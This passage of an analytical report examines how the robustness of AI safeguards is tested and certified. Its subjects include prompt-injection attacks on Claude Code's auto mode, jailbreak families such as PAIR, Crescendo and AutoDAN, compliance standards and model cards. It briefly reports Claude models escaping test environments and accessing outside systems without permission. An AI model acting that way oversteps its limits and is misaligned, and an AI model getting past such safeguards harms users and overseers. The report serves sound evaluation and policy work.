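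Some people at Anthropic described the results in sweeping terms. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as having said a month earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu added that the main risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic was more careful in the announcement, writing that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and that Trajectory Labs had measured the underlying models rather than every safeguard in a finished product.

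Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), published a successful attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He said he wanted to see how the 0% result held up against a targeted attack. He ran three variants against Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the variants succeeded three, three and four times, and each success let Rehberger run code of his choice on the user's computer.

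According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrased the reply as saying that auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier ...". Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" instead of treating it as a vulnerability to fix. Its position that the safeguard is present but not guaranteed to be robust is reasonable, but a reader of the August figures could easily have concluded that it was robust. Rehberger saw a mixed message. Crosley defends the reply as honest and thinks the 0% "should never have been marketed as a property of the product".

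Early in September Anthropic released versions of Claude Code in which auto mode approves fewer actions by itself. Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether the changes would have stopped Rehberger. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

The published failure rates for auto mode now run from 0% to 81%:

| Test | What the testers tried | Share that got through |
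|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Paid-tester study, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, August | Synthetic attacks in coding sessions, after hardening | 7% |
| Trajectory Labs, August | 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |
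| Rehberger, August | Three variants of one attack, five runs each | 60–80% |

These figures could all be correct, because Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August and each team tested it on different material. Someone who wanted to call auto mode safe or useless could find a figure here to support either claim.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

The 3/*n* limit for plain-request tests also applies when every attack fails. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate per attempt and the *n* attempts are independent. If all 720 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 0.42%. A higher true success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

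However, ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent trials. The agent meets the same planted text each time, and if it ignores the text once, it will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case, in which all ten runs always turn out alike, the test contains only 72 separate pieces of information and the bound is 4.1%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of attempts by a correction that depends on *ρ*, the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

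*n*_effective = 720 / (1 + 9*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from this result, because all 720 outcomes were the same. Ji and colleagues had a similar problem, since one prompt often led to several actions, and they calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole prompts. That method wouldn't help here, because resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros.

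The zero is also very little evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With auto mode off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if Trajectory Labs made 720 on each of the three models. Even if auto mode did nothing, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 independent attempts.

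The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's Auto-review switched on. That is a worse score than auto mode's zero, but the drop is better evidence that Auto-review has an effect than the zero is for auto mode, because many attacks succeeded without Auto-review.

Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. This made the comparison between models fairer, since the attacks weren't tailored to any of them. It also made the test static, and Anthropic describes no stage at which the testers studied refusals by the new models or auto mode and revised the attacks.

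All the bounds above assume that the next attack will resemble the 72 in the set. They limit an average over one collection of attacks, much as a plain-request test limits *q*. They don't limit *r*, because the best attacker can look outside the collection, as Rehberger did. Willison (2026), *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, comments on Rehberger's post of the same title and accepts a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction planted by the attacker. If Trajectory Labs had made 72,000 independent attempts with attacks like its own, the bound would have fallen to about 0.004%, but Rehberger's attack would have worked just as well.

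### What ten successes in fifteen can show

A single success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and Rehberger had ten. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if one of his variants had a 0.42% chance of success per run, the probability of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. His results refute the claim that auto mode was robust against skilled researchers with an ordinary copy of Claude Code, at least for that version.

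Rehberger's percentages are a poor guide to anything more general. With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%, and four with a rate between about 28% and 99%. More runs would narrow these ranges but wouldn't correct for how the attack was chosen. Rehberger designed it to work, and a researcher's published success rate normally leaves out the designs that failed. The rate also applies only once the agent has reached the attacker's material, which most users' agents may never do. The Next Web quotes him as calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

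Pooling the two tests would be a mistake because the combined success rate of 1.4% (10 successes in 735 attempts) is far too high for the attacks Trajectory Labs used and far too low for Rehberger's.

### Audits that leave out one of three tests

A developer can test a model repeatedly, improve it each time and still end up with a fragile one. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the usual cycle of attacking a model, training it on the successful attacks and attacking it again. Within three rounds, the attack success rate fell to a level defined as safe in the study.

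The protection didn't carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained models against one of three families of automated attacks. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewording a request based on the replies. Crescendo builds up to the request gradually over a conversation, and AutoDAN generates new jailbreaks from old ones. Attacks from outside the family a model was trained against still succeeded at double-digit rates. A red team that used only the family in the training data would have reported that the defense worked.

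The researchers then trained on several attack families together and varied the share of harmless requests in the training data. They tested whether each resulting model refused direct harmful requests, answered harmless ones, and withstood attacks from several families. No share of harmless requests produced a model that did all three.

An auditor with time for only two of the three tests could choose among three pairs, and two of those pairs let through models classed as not robust in the study. Only one pair leaves out the attacks, so a model presumably counts as non-robust if it fails whichever test the auditor omitted. The pair without the attacks is the most tempting because it is easy to run and covers both kinds of error, but it is exactly the plain-request test for presence.

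The study proposes that developers report all three results together. It also proposes a new model card field, "hardened_against", where the developer would list the attack families it had certified that version of the model against. A reader could then see that a model certified only against PAIR had no certificate for Crescendo. The field would take little effort to fill in and would be hard to misread as a general assurance.

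Its weakness is that a family's name doesn't indicate how strong the attack was. *CoER* shows that going from one attempt to eight can multiply the success rate by twenty, and a developer could truthfully list a family after a very short test. The field would need the attack budget beside each name. Even then, nobody can list a family that hasn't been thought of yet.

### What a red-team report must state

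Feffer and colleagues drew up a long list of questions for red-teamers to answer before, during and after their work. A claim of robustness needs answers to at least these:

- *System*: which version did the team attack, in which configuration, and with which safeguards on? Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so its results don't cover the protections built into the companies' browser extensions.
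- *Attackers*: how skilled were they, what access did they have, and what did they know about the safeguard? Did they revise their attacks after seeing it work?
- *Budget and stopping rule*: how many queries and how much computation, money and expert time did they use, including the time spent preparing the attacks? What had they agreed would end the search?
- *Scope*: which goals and kinds of attack did they try, and which did they leave out?
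- *Counting*: what counted as a success, and who judged it? How many separate scenarios were there, as well as how many attempts?
- *Comparison*: how often did the same attacks succeed with the safeguard switched off?
- *Later changes*: what did the developer alter after the test, and did anyone attack the altered version with new material, as Apollo Research did?

Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs test answers several of these questions. It names the software versions, separates the scenarios from the runs, and explains where the attacks came from. It also gives the rates without auto mode, which show that few attacks were left for auto mode to stop. It doesn't state how much effort went into optimising the attacks or why that work ended. On that evidence, Anthropic can claim that its latest models, with auto mode on or off, resist nearly all of a set of 72 injection attacks developed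 against an older Claude model. To claim that auto mode is robust, Anthropic would need to test it against attackers who set out to defeat it, and report how much effort they made before giving up.

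## What compliance checklists, certificates and laws ask for

Few customers read red-team reports. A hospital buying an AI assistant is more likely to ask the supplier for a certificate, and a regulator will ask whether the supplier has complied with the law. What they learn depends on what the standard or law requires. It may require a safeguard to exist, or it may require a process, such as a yearly risk review, and let the company choose its safeguards. If it requires a safeguard to withstand attack, somebody also has to decide how strong an attack the safeguard must withstand.

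### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. The standard covers a company's *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which the company runs its AI. A company can hire a certification body to audit this system against the standard. The company must write an AI policy, assess its risks, decide how to treat them, monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It must also write a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for leaving others out. One control in the standard's annex is to "define and document verification and validation measures" for the company's AI systems.

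All of this concerns process. The auditor checks that the company has considered the risk of its model helping with chemical weapons, decided how to treat that risk, and followed up. A company that decided a filter and a static test were enough, and then used both, can conform to the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic manages its AI in an orderly way, but nobody could have used it to predict whether Rehberger's attack on auto mode would work.

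A company can add a measure of robustness to its management system if it wants one. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, show how to do this with an early version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Testers send a model a set of hazardous prompts, then send the same prompts altered by well-known jailbreaks, and compare the shares of safe replies:

Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

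A model that replies safely to 95% of the plain prompts and 60% of the altered ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. The company sets a maximum gap for each hazard before release, and a larger gap leads to a new risk assessment and further mitigations. The auditor receives the prompts, replies, attack settings and model versions, and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed them.

This gives the auditor a result to check as well as paperwork. But the company chooses the maximum gap, and because the attacks are public and fixed in advance, a small gap is only a static result. A bad model can also have a small gap if, for example, it replies safely to 40% of plain prompts and 38% of altered ones. Readers therefore need both rates, which Goel and colleagues report along with the gap.

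### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework, published in 2023, is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes for organisations to achieve under each. The outcome closest to robustness, under "measure", is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. An organisation could find that every attacker can get past its filter, document this and still achieve that outcome. Under "manage" it must then choose a response to the risk, but it may choose to accept the risk.

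NIST asked for more in a 2024 supplement on generative AI, whose suggested actions include red-teaming the system for resilience to attacks such as prompt injection. This is adversarial testing, but the supplement sets no pass mark and companies don't have to follow it.

The framework also defines "robustness" more broadly than security researchers do. Its definition, taken from ISO, is that a robust system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances. An image classifier that still works in poor light is robust in this sense, even if an attacker can fool it by changing a few pixels. NIST covers attacks mainly under a different heading, "secure and resilient", so a supplier can truthfully call a product robust under the framework without having tested any attacks on it.

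### Articles 15 and 55 of the EU AI Act

The word "robustness" has the same problem in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies and recommends backups, so it mostly requires reliability.

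The Act treats resistance to attack as part of cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause model errors. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, because a provider whose system fails under attack may break the law even if its procedures are in order. But the protection only has to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the Act doesn't specify what kind of attacker a system must resist or what resources the attacker has. Whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is an "unauthorised third party" is also debatable. Someone who hides a prompt injection in a web page fits the description better.

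Regulators have had little chance to settle such questions. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the EU's AI Act in June 2026. The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

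Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The article sets no attack success rate above which a model fails. It separately requires providers to mitigate the risks, so a company that found a universal jailbreak for weapons requests couldn't just document it and do nothing. But a company that ran a weak test and found nothing would know of fewer risks to mitigate.

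### "Sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure"

The European Commission (2025) explains that providers can rely on the July 2025 safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice to meet these obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe.

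Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations, including that they be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and it requires providers to consider how they release and distribute the model. Its requirement that safeguards resist attack is more explicit than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework.

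In the notation used earlier, a safeguard is sufficiently robust if

*r*(𝒜, *b*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the highest probability of a successful attack that anyone is prepared to tolerate. Measure 5.1 doesn't fix the attackers 𝒜, the budget *b* or the limit *ε*. The release strategy narrows down 𝒜, since a company that only sells access to its model faces mostly people with accounts. The Code is more demanding about theft of the model itself. For that risk, Measure 6.1 has providers define a security goal that names the threat actors their security must stop.

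The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has an appendix on evaluations that asks providers to consider whether mitigations work as planned, whether anyone could circumvent or disable them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A refusal rate on plain requests answers only the first of these questions. The appendix also expects testers to match the realistic abilities of people who would misuse the model. According to its opening principles, the chapter will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Since Nasr and colleagues showed how badly static tests can mislead, a provider with only static results would have trouble calling them the state of the art.

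For a chemical-weapons filter on a hosted model, good evidence would come from people who knew the filter's design and attacked the product as customers receive it. The provider would state how much effort these attackers made and repeat the test after significant changes. For a model with downloadable weights, results with the provider's own filters switched on would be nearly worthless, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filters out. The provider would have to show how much data and computation it takes to train the refusals away. A template that METR (2025) wrote for companies following the Code has separate headings for safety mitigations and their effectiveness.

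The chapter applies to models, but many safeguards are in the software around them, so it has providers consider the surrounding system when they assess and mitigate risks. A provider could therefore count its filters towards Measure 5.1, but only for the products that use them.

The provider is the first to judge whether a safeguard is "sufficiently" robust. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining how its mitigations satisfy Measure 5.1. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, but the Code makes exceptions, for example when a provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

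The AI Office can disagree with a provider's reading of "sufficiently". The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. A provider could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An earlier issue, from October, records criticism that enforcement is slow and has limited resources. Until the Commission or a court rules on a particular safeguard, a provider can interpret "sufficiently" in any way it can defend.

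### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The two-page document describes four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

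1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't break into technical systems.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

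"Operating as intended" is close to what financial auditors call operating effectiveness. The company decides what it intends, so a filter with a specified threshold of 0.999 would pass.

The phrase can also be read more strictly. If a company intends its filter to stop skilled jailbreakers, an auditor has to find out whether it does. But this gives companies a reason to set low targets, because the more a company says its safeguard should withstand, the more likely the auditor is to report a failure.

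The first layer is mainly about what models do on their own. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the wording on break-ins to a series of incidents, including four in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. The four layers don't mention jailbreaks. Monitoring for chemical threats could include watching for jailbreaks, but a company could also read it as a requirement to measure how much chemistry its model knows.

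The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists from a White House statement:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
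| A published plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to use. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

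The auditor's job is also less clear than it was in September. The accord had the auditor assess the company's controls. According to the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An assessor examines the controls and gives an opinion. A monitor watches the models continuously and so becomes one of the controls, which means an auditor who did both would be assessing their own work.

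Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the complaint is fair. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would cover both an accounting firm that samples logs and a red team that spends a month attacking the product. The four layers don't specify which products the auditor examines, with what access, or whether anyone tries to defeat the safeguards. The reports go to the board committee, and the layers don't mention publishing them.

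The minimum standards due in January could fill some of these gaps. If they named a class of attackers and an attack budget, "operating as intended" would become a test of robustness. But the statement calls them "minimum internal standards", so the six companies may each write different ones. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might make the companies' standards more alike. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

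### Why checklists drift towards presence

It is easier to turn these texts into checklist items about presence than about robustness, partly because presence costs less to check. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a company has a policy and a filter. Attacking the filter takes skilled people, and few auditors employ them. The computing can be cheap, as it was for Chen and colleagues' search attack, but somebody has to adapt the attack to each product, get permission to run it and judge the results.

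Findings about presence also last longer than findings about robustness. An ISO certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter audit each year, which suits a management system that changes slowly. A robustness finding can become false as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak, even if the company has changed nothing. If a certification body put "withstands known attacks" on a three-year certificate, it would be vouching for the system against attacks not yet invented.

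The presence of a safeguard is also easier to enforce than its robustness. When a required document is missing, the company can hardly dispute it. When a regulator's red team breaks a filter, the company can reply that the testers had unrealistic access, that the answers they obtained were useless, or that its safeguard was "appropriate" anyway. Some laws avoid this dispute by holding a company to its own commitments. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. This approach is enforceable, but like the accord, it rewards a developer for promising little. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world.

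The difference between presence and robustness affects what officials can write guidance about. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An inspector can ask who holds each of these four responsibilities and get an answer, but there is no comparably simple answer to whether a filter is sufficiently robust.

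A shortened version of a requirement can also leave out robustness. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compared eight developers' safety policies with the Code in a table. The table's one-sentence summary of Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement appropriate mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle so that the risks are acceptable, but it omits the words about adversarial pressure. Anyone who graded a policy against that summary could give full marks for a list of mitigations.

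Adding up the items can also hide a serious failure. If only one of a checklist's 40 items is about attacks, a company that fails that item and passes the rest scores 97.5%, which looks excellent to a buyer who sees only the total.

### What checklists do well

Missing safeguards do damage, and checklists are good at finding them. An engineer can easily check whether a test environment can reach the internet. A checklist that included this check might have prevented some of the break-ins that Anthropic reported, without needing a clever attacker to find the problem. A red team, by contrast, may spend its whole budget on one interface and never notice that another has no filter.

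A shared list also makes companies comparable. The Future of Life Institute could compare eight developers only because the Code gave it a common set of headings. Without one, each company describes the safeguards it is proudest of, and a reader can't tell whether a competitor lacks them or didn't mention them. Smaller firms benefit too, because they can check that a filter is on even if they can't afford a month of expert attacks. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for these firms would leave gaps across the market.

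A checklist can also include attacks. AIUC-1, a new standard for AI agents, requires red-teaming and continuing technical tests, as Goel and colleagues note. Article 55 has similar requirements for the largest models. Even a crude item such as "Has the company red-teamed this product?" would expose a company that had never tried.

The crude item is weak because a company can satisfy it with the cheapest test available. Once a customer or regulator demands a tick, the company has little reason to pay for attackers who might prevent it from getting one. A better item would require the company to state who attacked the product, how long they kept trying and what they achieved. Readers could then distinguish a test in which two interns found nothing in an afternoon from one in which four specialists found a universal jailbreak in six weeks, though both companies could have ticked the crude item.

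## What model cards report and leave out

When a company discloses who attacked its product, for how long and with what result, it usually does so in the model card. But researchers designed model cards for a different purpose, and many of the numbers in them still describe ordinary use.

### From a short form to 319 pages

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card of a page or two with each trained model. The card had headings for intended use, test data and results, with the results broken down by traits such as age and skin type. One sample card described a program that detects smiles in photographs. The main worry was that a model might work worse for some people than for others, so the card paid little attention to attackers.

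With chatbots, developers had much more to report. Willison (2026) writes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages.

Developers still published model cards inconsistently in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without one, which critics said broke promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reported that a governance expert called the card Google later published "meager", and that Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card. xAI published one the following month.

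Google DeepMind now puts its full test results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, which the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes as providing "essential information". The threat domains and protocols are in documents such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so someone who reads only the card gets Google's summary of the evidence.

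### Three cards side by side

This table compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's (2025) card for Grok 4.1.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence** | Harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API, 99.53% on claude.ai | Refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio marked for refusal | Answered 7% of forbidden requests with reasoning on, 5% with it off |
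| **Robustness** | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours of attacks by one outside team | 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen prompt injections succeeds | Answered 2% of forbidden requests with a jailbreak added, 0% with reasoning off |
| **Attacker's access** | The model's interface, with notice of each block | Chain of thought for OpenAI's own team; the layer that blocked them for outside testers | The user's message or the system prompt |
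| **Adaptive attacks** | Yes | Yes in red-teaming, no in the fixed jailbreak sets | Single messages, with no follow-up to a refusal |
| **Attack budget** | 400 calls for the automated attacker; hours and requests for the outside team | Computation for part of the automated search | None in the table of results |
| **Configuration** | Filters on for hacking attacks, off for the harmful requests above | Filters on for SecureBio, off for OpenAI's jailbreak scores | The underlying model |

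Readers can't use the presence percentages to rank the three models, because each percentage comes from a different set of requests. The robustness entries are even less alike. One covers attempts to write working exploits, another covers attacks hidden in material the model reads, and the third covers single messages from a user.

Anthropic gives the fullest account of an attack. Its automated attacker is a language model without safeguards, which tries to get Fable 5.1 to complete tasks such as building ransomware. The attacker gets feedback when a filter blocks it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Outside teams also attacked Fable 5.1. One of them, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Another, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker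 to send 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful answers to two questions in the second group.

The result from Trajectory Labs depends on how breaks are counted. The firm reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work and that six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers produced an exploit but used a second, weaker model for the crucial steps. Anthropic counts these as failures to break Fable 5.1 "alone" and expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That may be true, but the card describes no control test in which the same people spent the same 74 hours with only the weaker model.

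The name "Fable 5.1" also refers to different setups in different parts of the card. In the chapter on hacking, it means the model with its filters on. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic tested the model without the production filters, and the claude.ai result adds only the product's standing instructions. Those instructions cut the rate of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%, although Anthropic graded strictly and many of the replies it counted as harmful discouraged the behaviour in question. A company that builds on the API has to write its own instructions, so the 0.47% figure doesn't apply to its product.

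### Wording that merges presence with robustness

In its card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) introduces its safeguards with the words "To improve robustness" and then reports a refusal test that measures the model's willingness to help with serious crimes. The company concludes that the model presents "a low risk for malicious use". The test covers only plain requests, but a reader could easily take the refusal rate as evidence of robustness.

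The Grok 4.1 figures are odder, because the model answered 7% of forbidden requests sent plainly but only 2% of those sent with a jailbreak. Perhaps it had learned to recognise the wording of common jailbreaks and treat it as a warning. An attacker would do better to send the plain request, so the 2% can't be an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. It is mainly evidence that the chosen jailbreaks were poor.

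A score against one known attack can mislead in a similar way. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. When Anthropic brought the model back in July 2026, a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is good evidence that the patch worked, but it doesn't cover any other technique, and the figure is reassuring only if attackers can't retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

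OpenAI often measures a model's robustness by comparing it with the previous model. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust than its predecessors" and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need to find the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse, or whether a new attack would succeed more often.

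Comparisons with a predecessor can also overstate the newer model's improvement if the developer collects its test attacks from successes against the older one. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on a random 10% of attacks. In a test of only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model refuses nothing and the new one refuses 90%. OpenAI's cybersecurity set can't be that lopsided, since Sol refused more than half of it, but a milder bias would still exaggerate the improvement.

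Anthropic's card contains a subtler example. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, most products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the filters fired consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no "uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8". But nobody in those tests was trying to get past the filters. The conclusion holds for people who ask openly, but whether it also holds for people who try to evade the filters depends on the robustness tests, which Anthropic does point readers to.

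The handover to Opus 4.8 also makes the attack results harder to interpret. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Anthropic can reasonably say that its strongest model didn't help the attacker, but the product did, and an auditor whose rule is "give no help with ransomware" would have to count that as a failure.

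The card's headline result is that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The company rates severity by how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A critical jailbreak would rate as severe on all four, so the statement could be true even if a powerful but hard-to-find jailbreak existed. SecurityBrief UK describes the proposed scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and reports Anthropic's view that no common standard exists.

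Without such a standard, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. In June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. If a scale has published definitions, readers can at least see which claim a developer is making.

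### Results with and without safeguards

An attack's chance of success depends on the model's knowledge as well as its safeguards. Let *g* be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and *c* the chance that the model then gives help that works. The attack succeeds with probability *g* × *c*, if getting past the safeguards doesn't make the answer worse.

Suppose *g* is 50% and the model has so little knowledge that *c* is only 2%. Attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the product looks safe. If the developer's next model has the same safeguards but a *c* of 60%, attacks succeed 30% of the time. A reader could not have predicted this increase from the 1% alone, but one who also knew *c* could have divided 1% by 2% and learned that the safeguards stopped only half of the attacks.

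In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), FAR.AI asked companies to test models before and after adding safety measures and to publish both sets of results. Few companies published both. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but not for the finished products, while Google published results only for the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

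FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four models. It measured their knowledge of chemistry with questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied:

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
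| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The middle column shows that o1's safety depended much more on its refusals than Claude's or Gemini's did, although all three look equally safe in the right-hand column. FAR.AI concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through an API as long as nobody stole or retrained it.

That conclusion needs a third measurement, because a dangerous request without a jailbreak tests only whether a safety constraint is present. FAR.AI itself called for tests under attack, which matter because harmfulness scores ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.9 in its separate trial of 11 jailbreak methods on four models.

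Practice has improved since then, at least at the companies with the most capable models. Anthropic now sells one model in two forms, and its card reports both the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off and the results of attacks on Fable 5.1 with them on. In one test, a model must turn one of several known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, with some of the browser's protections removed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. Lack of ability therefore can't explain a failed attempt to get this kind of exploit from Fable 5.1. Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

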